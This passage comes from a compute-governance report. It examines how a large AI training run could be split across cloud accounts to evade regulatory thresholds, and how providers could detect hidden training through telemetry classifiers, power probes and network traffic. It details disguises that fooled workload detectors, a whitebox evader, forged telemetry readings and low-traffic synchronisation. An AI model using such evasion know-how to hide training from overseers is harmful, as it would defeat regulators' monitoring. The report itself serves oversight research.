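| Covenant-72B | Anyone | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

Each participant in Covenant-72B held a complete copy of the model on at least eight accelerators. It trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so it spent 94.5% of the time computing. The links were modest, with download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of at most 110.

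The exchange was this quick because the participants sent so little data. Each replica sent only the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each. Douillard and colleagues had found in their streaming experiments that leaving out values harmed the model, but Covenant's method, SparseLoCo, stores what a replica leaves out and adds most of it to the next round's update, so the information arrives late instead of being lost. Together, the selection and rounding made the updates more than 146 times smaller than uncompressed ones.

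An open run also has to deal with careless or dishonest participants. Software tested whether each contribution improved the model's predictions, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. The second test helps expose anyone copying another participant's work. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the run used updates from about 17 of them. At least 70 took part at some point. Participation fell below expectations midway, and the team had to lengthen the training schedule to reach its target.

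The finished model is competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size, though not with current leading ones. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's older Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, it scored 80.6% to Llama's 84.3%. These scores show that training over the internet can produce a respectable model, but they can't isolate the effect of training that way because, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models' training text and methods also differed.

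DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, so participants with little memory can't take part. Pluralis Research has instead trained models of about 8 billion parameters by dividing the model among sites, which pass intermediate results to one another. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread, because the machines that generate attempts at problems can use weights that are a few updates old. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on attempts from more than 800 machines, which used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training.

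Epoch AI found that the compute used in projects that train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. At the end of 2025, these projects were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest runs. If both rates held, they would take five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI thinks the methods could probably work at frontier scale, but doubts that the projects will gather enough chips this decade. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

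The shortage of chips limits volunteer projects more than compute structuring. A company with the money to train a frontier model can rent chips in data centres, which have much better connections than homes. Epoch AI's doubts about volunteers therefore give a regulator little reason to rule out a large run by a rich developer with several accounts. Google's run across four regions, though smaller than Covenant-72B, is better evidence of what such a developer could do.

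### Companies that join their own data centres

The largest developers can avoid most of these compromises by laying private fibre-optic cable between their sites. With a fast enough link, they can synchronise after every step as usual, without losing quality. Google split its training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested a similar approach on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

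In a 2025 study of AI's power problem, Epoch AI considered a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times larger than Grok 4's, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in total and be joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of cable, with a bandwidth of 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites.

Each training step would take just under 5 seconds. Light would travel the length of the cable in about 24 milliseconds, and the whole exchange between sites would take about 220 milliseconds, so at worst the run would last 105 days instead of 100. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get the power, because using several sites requires permits in many places and creates more ways to fail.

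Training over dedicated cable between sites offers little to a developer trying to hide a run. The developer has to dig trenches or lease cable along known routes, and normally owns or controls every site. A tenant renting from rival cloud companies could hardly lay cable between their buildings. It might get a fast connection between two regions of the same provider, but that provider would carry the traffic and could see both ends. Secretly splitting a run across cloud companies therefore depends on how well low-communication training works at sizes that nobody had publicly tested by May 2026.

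### From tested models to frontier runs

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated by extrapolation that a run spread over many small sites would cost more than one on a single cluster but could still exceed every existing compute threshold. Tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers are among the most promising countermeasures the paper considers.

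Rahman's simulator multiplies the computation the chips perform by several efficiency terms, each between 0 and 1. The term for the gap between exchanges usually reduces the result by 2 to 10%, and the term for compression reduces it by about 1%. The largest loss generally comes from averaging replicas that have moved in different directions. The term for this loss ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 in the runs Rahman modelled. At 0.15, a developer gets only about a seventh of the benefit it would get from the same computation in one cluster.

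Rahman fitted the main terms to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 replicas. The conclusions extrapolate to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman describes the extrapolations as typically pessimistic, and Covenant-72B supports this for compression. The simulator had assumed that developers could shrink updates 16-fold, and Rahman raised the figure to 150-fold after seeing the Covenant-72B results.

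But Covenant-72B provides much less evidence about the term that matters most, the number of replicas. It raised the tested model size to 72.7 billion parameters, but its average of 17 replicas barely exceeds the range of the earlier experiments, so it doesn't show what happens with hundreds. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text for very large runs and is willing to train for up to two years, and acknowledges that both assumptions favour evasion. Rahman argues that the qualitative finding is robust, but the precise figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

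In May 2026, Rahman called Covenant-72B the largest published run based on DiLoCo. It would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 208 times as much to reach California's 10^26. If training over the internet kept growing 20-fold annually, it would reach the first threshold in about a year and the second in less than two. That growth rate does not determine whether a company could already reach them with rented clusters.

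The more pieces such a company split a run into, the further it would have to go beyond what researchers have tested. Splitting the Llama run among four accounts would need four replicas. Researchers have tested that number repeatedly, but only on models up to about a fifth of Llama's size. Splitting a run of 10^27 FLOP in parallel so that every account stayed below 10^25 would need more than a hundred replicas, at least six times as many as in the experiments behind Rahman's estimates.

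## Telling training from other computing by telemetry

Splitting a run among several accounts doesn't change the kind of work each account does. If four accounts share the Llama run in parallel, each has about 2,750 chips making forward and backward passes for 100 days, and occasional exchanges with the other three change little inside its cluster. A provider that can recognise training can therefore recognise its own piece of the run without knowing about the others. Workload classification means judging from measurements, mainly telemetry, whether a job is training, inference or something else. Telemetry is the routine readings that providers take from running hardware, such as power draw and memory use.

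### What a provider can measure

Heim and colleagues sorted the technical data about a customer's jobs into levels, listed here from least to most intrusive.

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a tenant distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware ordered | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster traffic and energy | Power draw, data passing between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably by running more slowly |
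| Chip-level counters | How busy the cores and the memory are | Some do | Yes, probably by running more slowly |
| Code and data | Programs, training text, settings | No | Not assessed |

The hardware order shows whether a customer could have trained a large model, but not whether it did. Reading the customer's code would show that, but providers promise not to read it unless maintaining the cluster or obeying a legal order requires it. Classification therefore depends on the two levels between these, which can still reveal something about a customer's work. Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often collect such data already to tune their services.

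*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready each kind of monitoring is. Providers could already use billing records, classify workloads if customers cooperate, and find large computing jobs from power readings, though power readings alone wouldn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. On-chip counters that keep a tamper-resistant tally of operations still need research.

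Early classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre reached 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to a commercial cloud. Researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might also be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against tenants trying to fool them, but two studies have since begun to do so.

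### Why training leaves a trace

Because of the backward pass, training takes roughly three times as much energy as running inference on the same text, and disguising the workload can't remove that extra energy use. But a provider can't see how much text a chip has processed. A chip that ran at full load for an hour could have trained on some amount of text or run inference on about three times as much. Energy use gives a useful upper limit on how much training a tenant could have done, but it doesn't show that the tenant trained.

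In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested whether a snapshot of a chip's activity could identify training. They measured how many calculations an H100 performed per byte fetched from memory in 286 configurations that involved no training. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range typical of training. When a language model reads a long prompt, for example, it processes many tokens at once, much as it does in the forward pass of training.

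The detectors therefore look at how the readings change over time. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, while inference has no weight update. The update changes every weight the job is training but does little arithmetic with each, so memory speed probably limits it and the chip draws less power during this step.

In a large cluster, thousands of chips go through the cycle together, so the power swings are large enough to show up on the electricity grid. Large training clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second each time a training step ends, which happens every few seconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power swings in data centres. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the US utility Dominion that contained a regular cycle about every 2.5 seconds. Observers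 first took it for a grid stability problem.

### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari built their detector from nine readings that NVIDIA's standard management software already provides: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out over the chip's connection to its host computer. The software reads them once a second without measurably slowing the job, which matters for commercial use. An earlier method based on a debugging tool made jobs take at least 13 times as long.

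They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop part to the B200, for a total of about 117 chip-hours.

| Kind of run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Training disguised as something else | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Other work, such as simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining | 185 |

They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, variability and signs of a repeating cycle. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees that each sort a window through a series of yes-or-no questions. They divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four.

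The forest correctly classified 98.2% of windows as training or not training. It detected 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows of other work (its false-positive rate). Shortening the windows to 5 seconds hardly changed the accuracy.

The 98.2% must include the disguised runs, although the paper describes it inconsistently. The abstract gives it as the result for "the whole corpus", while the results section introduces it as a baseline without disguised workloads. A footnote puts the number of runs behind it at 1,396, and only 983 would remain without the 421 disguised runs. The test assigned whole runs to groups at random, so the forest had usually seen other runs with the same disguise during training. The 98.2% therefore measures how well the detector recognises honest jobs and familiar disguises. A version trained without any disguised runs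 averaged 97.6% on honest workloads of a kind missing from its training data.

The detector worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine chip models and tested it on honest jobs on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate whichever model they left out. Training it on one consumer chip and testing it on data-centre chips often gave less than 50% accuracy, but a provider would have no reason to train it that way.

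### Training in disguise

The two researchers then spent five rounds alternately evading and improving the detector. In each round they invented ways to disguise training, measured how many got past the current detector, and retrained it on the disguises they had invented. The last column of the table is the most informative because it gives the detection rate for a disguise the detector had not seen, after retraining on others.

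| General kind of disguise | Detector trained only on honest jobs | Retrained detector, disguise unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular use of the chip | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Low memory use, or imitation of other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations, on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips | 72–100% | 100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the detector | not tested | 43–87% |

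A detector trained only on data from honest customers is easy to fool. Retraining it on disguises helps a great deal, even against disguises not included in the retraining, for which the average was 95.2%, or 92.2% with the last row included. The detector always caught the disguises that were included. A cloud company would find that last result harder to repeat, because it can only retrain on disguises it has discovered, and a successful one looks like an ordinary customer.

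In the fifth round, shown in the last row, the evader could study the inner workings of the fourth-round detector, but not of the one that produced the 43 to 87%. The fourth-round detector caught between 6 and 100% of the disguised training, depending on the disguise. The 43 to 87% comes from a later version, which Rahman and Tajdari had retrained on other disguises from the same round.

The 43% comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA leaves very little trace when it is mixed with inference. Developers don't normally pretrain models this way, so this worst result is weak evidence about the large runs that compute thresholds are meant to catch. When the evader trained all the weights, the detector averaged 87%.

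The detector most easily caught disguises that used several chips, at 99.6% or better. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the traffic between chips, which has a pattern in training that is hard to hide. They may be right, but none of their nine counters directly measures the fast links between chips, so the detector can only have picked up the traffic through its effects on other readings.

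### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 instead of reading the chip's own counters. They sampled the current about 10 million times a second, for 5 seconds at a time. An auditor could own such a probe, and the chip's operator would have no software to tamper with.

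They made 930 recordings of undisguised workloads, using 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their classifier, also built from random forests, sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%. Accuracy was still about 95% at 1/256 of the original sampling rate, because nearly all the useful variation is slower than 20,000 cycles per second.

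The main sign of training was the weight update, visible as a short quiet stretch in the current. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training under four kinds of disguise. When trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth, the classifier detected at least 99% of the traces, except for LoRA diluted with inference, where it detected 48 to 88%. They then added a rule that searches the recording for a single brief dip of the right depth and frequency, which raised detection to at least 98%. However, they already knew about that disguise when they designed the rule, and the rule caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it.

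The study also found that, on four of the models, the disguised jobs trained 28 to 69% more slowly than an ordinary fine-tune. If the same slowdowns applied to a quarter of the Llama run, that quarter would need 9 to 21 million chip-hours instead of 6.6 million. A tenant who disguises training therefore has to order more chip-hours, and the size of the order is the measurement that a tenant can least distort.

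The inference recordings covered only processing prompts, not generating answers. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the speed of this step, like that of the weight update, usually depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. A real chatbot service might therefore look more like training to this probe than the recordings suggest, but nobody has published a test of this.

### How much the evader knows

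Rahman and Tajdari call an evader who knows the detector a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an informed evader should instead be the normal assumption. Two states that distrust each other would never accept a detector they couldn't inspect, it argues, so both would receive a copy under the agreement. The post recommends publishing the method, keeping only the timing and choice of measurements secret, and relying on signals that are expensive to suppress. It concedes that expense won't stop an evader who doesn't care about money.

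Unlike a treaty inspector, a cloud company watching its own tenants can keep its classifier secret and retrain it without telling anyone, so a tenant would have to work from published research and guess the rest. The rates for unseen disguises therefore seem the fairer guide for cloud companies, though a tenant can practise on the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari released.

But some of the largest developers run their own data centres, and others belong to companies that rent out chips. If the law made these firms monitor themselves, the people with a reason to evade the detector could be colleagues of the people operating it. In that case the post's assumption looks right, and the relevant figure is the 6 to 100% for the detector the evader knew. Rahman and Tajdari want more rounds, since one round with an informed evader can't show whether the detector keeps getting harder to beat or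 the evader always beats it when given a fresh copy.

### Whether the readings are genuine

All the results from the nine counters depend on the readings being real. This is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary cloud tenant, because the tenant controls only its own programs, and the provider reads the counters from the underlying system software, which the provider controls. If the provider hands over whole machines and lets the tenant install that software too, the tenant may be able to supply false readings, and the provider would have to rely on rack power and network traffic instead.

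A developer that owns the hardware can simply forge the numbers, or replay old ones from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would prevent this:

- a path for reading the counters that the operator can't alter
- a signature from the chip on every reading, so that nobody can substitute another
- a check at start-up that the monitoring program is the approved one

Existing chips fall short of this. The H100 has counters for operations and data transfers, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the available designs against someone determined to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

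An independent power meter offers a partial check in the meantime. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into a 1 Hz smart meter and found that the chip's reported power tracked the meter well for honest jobs. The meter also captured power used outside the AI chip, which the chip's counters missed. Several of the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, which raised that power to between 180 and 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for honest AI and scientific jobs. Meters can also be wrong, though. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstate consumption, and that Meta's engineers correct the readings using upstream sensors.

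*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines what an outside verifier can learn when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. The verifier sets the chip a task and times the reply. In one version, the task is a set of puzzles that require many calculations, and a chip busy with other work takes longer to solve them. In another, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that needs all of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late.

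The tests worked. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the random data out of memory, causing a delay that revealed it. But the only AI work that Monfared and colleagues ran alongside the puzzles was inference, so their experiments show that the tests can detect a busy chip but not whether they can tell training from other work. They also give no false-positive or detection rates. The continuous puzzles consume power and slow down legitimate work, while the memory test hardly slows anything but takes 60 gigabytes away from honest customers. These tests might suit an inspector checking that chips are idle, as some treaty proposals would require, better than a cloud company with paying tenants.

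### From test scores to suspects

Suppose a provider has 1,000 tenants who all say they aren't training models, but five of them are. The provider tests each tenant once with a detector as good as Rahman and Tajdari's.

| | Tenants | Chance of a flag | Tenants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training covertly | 5 | 98.9% | about 5 |
| Not training | 995 | 3.06% | about 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | | about 35 |

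Although the detector is right 98% of the time, six out of every seven tenants it flags are innocent, because innocent tenants far outnumber the others. In the experiments, 97% of flagged windows were training, but training made up roughly half of all windows there.

The example is also optimistic because it treats 3.06% as the chance of wrongly flagging a tenant, when it appears to be the chance of wrongly flagging one 30-second window. A month contains 86,400 such windows, so a chip doing no training would produce about 2,600 false alarms. A provider that acted on a single flagged window would end up suspecting every tenant, so it has to combine many windows into one judgement about each tenant.

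Repeating the test removes most false alarms if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one window does not make a mistake in the next more likely. The chance of two false alarms in a row would then be 3.06% of 3.06%, or slightly less than one in a thousand. Requiring two flags would reduce the 30 innocent suspects to about one and still catch nearly all of the five who were training.

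The errors probably aren't independent. If a tenant's chatbot service resembles training at noon, it will very likely resemble training a minute later, because the same program is still running. In the extreme case, the detector would always misjudge the same 3% of innocent tenants and never the rest, so after a year of measurements the provider would have the same 30 suspects as after the first test. The detector's misses did cluster in this way when training was disguised, with some disguises escaping about half the time and others almost never. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how the false alarms were spread over innocent jobs, which is what a provider would most need to know.

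The same uncertainty affects the hardest disguises. If the detector flagged 43% of a covert trainer's windows and 3% of every other tenant's, the trainer would stand out within an hour, even though the detector would miss most of its windows. But if a few innocent tenants were also flagged in 43% of their windows, the trainer would not stand out. The researchers measured the false-positive rate on 537 runs they chose themselves, and they acknowledge that these did not include a service answering many users at once, although such services are common in a large cloud.

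A provider can detect training more reliably by combining measurements that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as chip counters and power at the rack. It can also raise or lower the probability threshold at which the detector flags a window of telemetry. A regulator looking for a secret project would set a lower threshold, and accept more false alarms, than a cloud company worried about offending its customers.

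Testing fewer tenants brings the biggest improvement. Training just under 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s at the 40% rate used earlier, so even one piece of a carefully divided run is a very large order. If only 20 of the 1,000 tenants rent that much, and the five covert trainers are among them, the test wrongly flags fewer than one of the other 15 on average. Stretching the work over a longer period would reduce the number of chips but not the total chip-hours billed.

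Heim and colleagues propose a procedure like this. The provider identifies customers whose hardware could train a frontier model, asks each what the hardware is for, checks the answer with the classifier, and follows up if the result is unclear. Asking first also deals with a problem the example left out, which is that many large tenants train models openly. A detector would flag them correctly, but those flags would be of no interest to a regulator.

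### From eight chips to eighty thousand

The largest machine in either study had eight accelerators. The Meta data centre that Ardestani and colleagues describe has 83,000 accelerators and draws 150 megawatts across five buildings. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with at most 70 billion parameters and used only NVIDIA chips, which leaves out Google's and Amazon's own designs. Their disguises also relied on a standard programming framework. A developer able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips could afford engineers to write lower-level code, and nobody knows how well the detector would work against it.

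Large runs should be easier to recognise. Many chips working in step produce a stronger rhythm than one, and the multi-chip disguises were the least successful at evading the detector. A provider can also compare thousands of chips with one another, which isn't possible in a test on a single machine.

The rhythm of the whole site's power use is less dependable, because operators have good reasons to remove it. *EasyRider*, for example, proposes a system for reducing sudden swings in power. A company might install one only to protect its electrical equipment, but it would probably still weaken the signal at the site's power connection. Readings from individual chips would matter more at such a site. But reading the chips once a second is rather slow for a 2.5-second cycle, and too slow to follow a much faster one accurately.

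Power readings might even show that several sites are working on the same job. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, start from the fact that in ordinary synchronous training every site waits for the others at each step, so all of them rise and fall together. Their method takes the power readings that grid operators already collect each second at substations, removes the slow drift, and calculates how much of the remaining variation the sites have in common. For N sites that vary by similar amounts, with an average correlation of ρ between any two, the resulting index is

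SI = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The index is 1/3 for three unrelated sites, 0.8 for three sites with a correlation of 0.7, and 1 for three perfectly synchronised sites. In a simulated power grid with three AI data centres, the index separated synchronised periods from normal ones by a wide margin.

A real grid would be noisier, and a high score shows only that the sites' activity rises and falls together, not that they are training one model. The method would also work best on runs that synchronise at every step, which a developer trying to hide is least able to carry out because doing so across distant sites needs very fast links. With low-communication training, the replicas in the earlier Llama example would synchronise only every 43 minutes, and under Google's decoupled method they need not run at the same speed. Each site would keep its own rhythm between exchanges, so the exchanges themselves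 are a more promising way to link the sites.

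## Linking parts of a run by network traffic

Several clusters that are each known to be running training may be training different models. Data passing between them might show that they are training the same one, because replicas that never exchange data become separate models. Encryption hides the content of almost all such traffic, so an outsider usually has to judge from its volume, its timing and the addresses at either end.

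### What the parts have to send

In a parallel split, each replica sends out its updates and receives the other replicas' updates throughout the run. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one complete update is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the replicas exchange updates after every step, each replica must send 1,600 / 10 = 160 gigabits per second. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, the average falls to 1,600 / 5,000 = 0.32 gigabits per second, which is about 3.5 terabytes a day.

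Compression reduces this further. Covenant-72B, the large public run over the internet, made its updates about 146 times smaller.

| How the replicas exchange updates | Average sending rate per site | Data sent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 160 Gbit/s | 1,700 TB |
| Every 100 steps | 1.6 Gbit/s | 17 TB |
| Every 500 steps | 0.32 Gbit/s | 3.5 TB |
| Every 500 steps, with Covenant-72B's compression | 2–4 Mbit/s | 24–47 GB |

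The last row is a range because the saving depends on whether the 146-fold compression is measured relative to two-byte or four-byte numbers. The row is also hypothetical, because Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps and its developers did not test that compression with gaps of 500 steps.

A sequential split needs far less traffic. The developer copies the weights once at each handover, which is 200 gigabytes here, or a few times more if the copy includes the optimiser's running records. Four accounts make three handovers, so the weights add up to 600 gigabytes over the whole run, about a sixth of what one replica in the 500-step example sends in a day. Each handover looks like any other large file copy. Downloading the published Llama model, for example, moves 810 gigabytes. If both accounts are with the same provider, the weights may never leave its network. Traffic is therefore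 weak evidence about sequential splits, and the rest of this section is mostly about parallel ones.

Whether a parallel split stands out depends on how much data other tenants send. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives 100 gigabits per second as a typical capacity for one link at a data centre's edge. A replica that synchronised at every step would fill more than one such link, while one that synchronised every 500 steps would use about 0.3% of one link's capacity.

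A chatbot service can send more than that. Cankaya and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that a chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and that each token is sent to the customer with about 200 bytes of formatting. A thousand chips would then send 3.2 gigabits per second, ten times as much as the replica in the 500-step example. A large volume of outgoing data is therefore not by itself a sign of training.

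### Three places to watch from

What the traffic reveals depends on who is watching and what else they know.

| Observer | Volume | Timing | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, at the cluster's edge | Total for each tenant, next to the number of chips it rents | Comparable with the activity of the chips | An address, and the tenant behind it if the provider hosts both ends |
| Internet carrier | Total between two addresses | Bursts, mixed with other traffic from the same site | An address, but not what equipment is there |
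| Inspector with a device on the cable | Everything that passes through the cable | A time for every record | An address, and later the content of selected records |

The provider has a big advantage because it already knows that a tenant has rented thousands of accelerators and can check whether they seem to be training. Sending the example's 200-gigabyte update over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 16 seconds, so simple low-communication training would produce a short burst of traffic every 83 minutes. If the chips also paused during each burst, the provider would have a good reason to connect the traffic to the chips' activity.

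The direction of traffic also helps distinguish a training replica, which repeatedly sends and receives data, from a backup of the weights, which only sends it, and a model download, which only receives it. A provider that hosts both clusters can match data leaving one with data arriving at the other. If a competitor hosts the second cluster, the IP address may identify the competitor, but only the competitor knows which of its tenants is using that address.

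An internet carrier can see data moving between two addresses without knowing whether either end has accelerators. It can't compare bursts of traffic with chip activity, and it has many more customers to consider.

An inspector with a device on the cable could learn the most. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes devices that copy traffic without interrupting it. All traffic between a data centre and the outside world must cross a few fibre-optic links at the edge of the site. Cankaya estimates that tapping those links would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, compared with roughly 0.2 to 1.5% for tapping the much faster links between the chips inside.

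In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the device calculates a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but can't be turned back into the data. The operator keeps the data and the inspector receives only the hashes, so the inspector would not need to read the traffic as it passes. Later, the inspector picks records at random, and the operator has to produce them in a secure facility, which checks them against the hashes and the work the operator declared. If one record in a thousand is misreported, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

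The device would sit just inside the point where the data centre removes the outer layer of encryption. If the data is still encrypted there, the operator has to store the keys as well.

This arrangement suits split runs quite well. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a device at the edge prevents the results of hidden work from leaving the building, but not the work itself. But a replica has to send out updates throughout the run, and the operator would have to account for them as part of some declared job.

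Nobody has built the complete network tap yet, and it would work only if data could not leave the site except through the cables it monitors, so the whole site would have to be guarded. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count network taps among six possible layers of verification for a treaty between states. They write that engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but that researchers still have to work out how to confirm, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster ran only the work its operator claims. An ordinary cloud company has no such device and would have to rely on the volume, timing and addresses of the traffic.

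### Why Seferis and Fist disagree with Rahman

Seferis and Fist argue that network traffic would reveal a parallel split even if low-communication methods reduced that traffic a thousandfold. In the example above, that would leave 0.16 gigabits per second, or 1.7 terabytes a day. They also expect the exchanges to come at regular intervals. They say a training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so a provider could treat any apparent training job that does as suspicious. They concede that this approach fails if replicas can train with almost no communication.

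Robi Rahman comes close to the opposite conclusion in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which considers whether monitoring internet traffic could reveal distributed training. Rahman judges that the requirements "appear to favor evaders" but calls for more research.

Seferis and Fist assume the observer is a cloud provider that has a handful of very large tenants and has checked their identities. Rahman assumes it is someone monitoring the internet for a developer that owns its hardware and has spread it over many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. No cloud company is involved in that case, so the observer has no list of the sites.

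They also assume very different amounts of traffic. Rahman calculates that such sites could together exceed 10^25 FLOP while each used less than 40 megabits per second. The average US household connection can download at 310 megabits per second and upload at 57. Each paper could be right about its own case, because the carrier would have to find unremarkable customers among millions, while the provider only has to explain the traffic of a few tenants it already has reason to notice.

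A run split across rented clusters is closer to the case that Seferis and Fist describe, but some of their assumptions are out of date. They relied on experiments that cut communication 500-fold. Covenant-72B cut it more than 4,000-fold by communicating only every 30 steps and compressing the data it sent. The same reduction would bring traffic in the 100-billion-parameter example to well under 100 megabits per second, which a provider would be unlikely to notice by volume alone.

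The traffic pattern may also be less regular than expected. Google's streaming and decoupled methods, both ordinary engineering improvements, spread out the exchanges, which makes searching for evenly spaced bursts less reliable.

The claim that training jobs don't communicate with the outside world is also too strong. Developers may back up weights to another site, and pretraining and reinforcement learning runs that span several sites send weights or updates between them for ordinary engineering reasons.

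The argument still holds in a narrower form. If a provider has classified a cluster's job as apparent training, and the cluster repeatedly exchanges data in both directions with another large cluster, the provider has reason to ask why, even if the volume is modest, though the explanation will often be innocent.

*Beyond Training* (2026) is more pessimistic. It states that low-communication training can make each site's computing and bandwidth use look the same as that of non-AI work, a claim it takes from earlier literature and does not measure. This is plausible for bandwidth at small sites that send compressed updates, but for computing it is hard to reconcile with the telemetry experiments, which detected most training even when it was disguised.

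### What experiments have detected

No published experiment appears to have used network traffic to detect a real training run split across accounts or providers. Researchers have tested parts of the task separately.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) investigates why some customers' jobs ran slowly on a large Huawei Cloud training platform. Customers kept the details of their jobs private, so the software used network switch records of when each transfer started, how long it lasted, how large it was, and which machines it connected. It put any two chips that exchanged data into the same group, then used the layout of the machines to merge groups that belonged together.

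The software did not need the content of the traffic. Using one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 chips, it found 19 separate training jobs, which the internal customers confirmed. In five other jobs of 1,024 chips each, it correctly identified which connections synchronised replicas and which passed intermediate results between layers. It also reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3%.

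These results show how much a provider can learn from records it may already keep. But all the jobs ran on a training platform, so the software didn't have to distinguish training from other work. The jobs also synchronised constantly over fast internal links, and nobody was trying to hide them. Between clouds, grouping any machines that exchange data would also connect a tenant with its customers, its suppliers and every website it uses.

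Some smaller studies look at federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model and send updates to a central server. This resembles low-communication training more closely. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) simulated the devices on one desktop computer and recorded the size, direction and timing of the data packets. Its best classifier distinguished two types of neural network, one typically used for images and the other for sequences, in all 23 test recordings. *FLARE* (2025) applied a similar idea to encrypted Wi-Fi traffic.

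Newer models seem harder to tell apart. *FLINT* (2026), a study of federated learning over 5G networks, found that coarse communication statistics were not enough to distinguish modern model families. All three studies were about identifying which kind of model is being trained, but a cloud provider would first need to know whether the traffic comes from training.

The most relevant test so far is a staged one in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a study published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) rented two machines with two NVIDIA A100 chips each and measured the traffic between them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, first in the ordinary way and then with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps.

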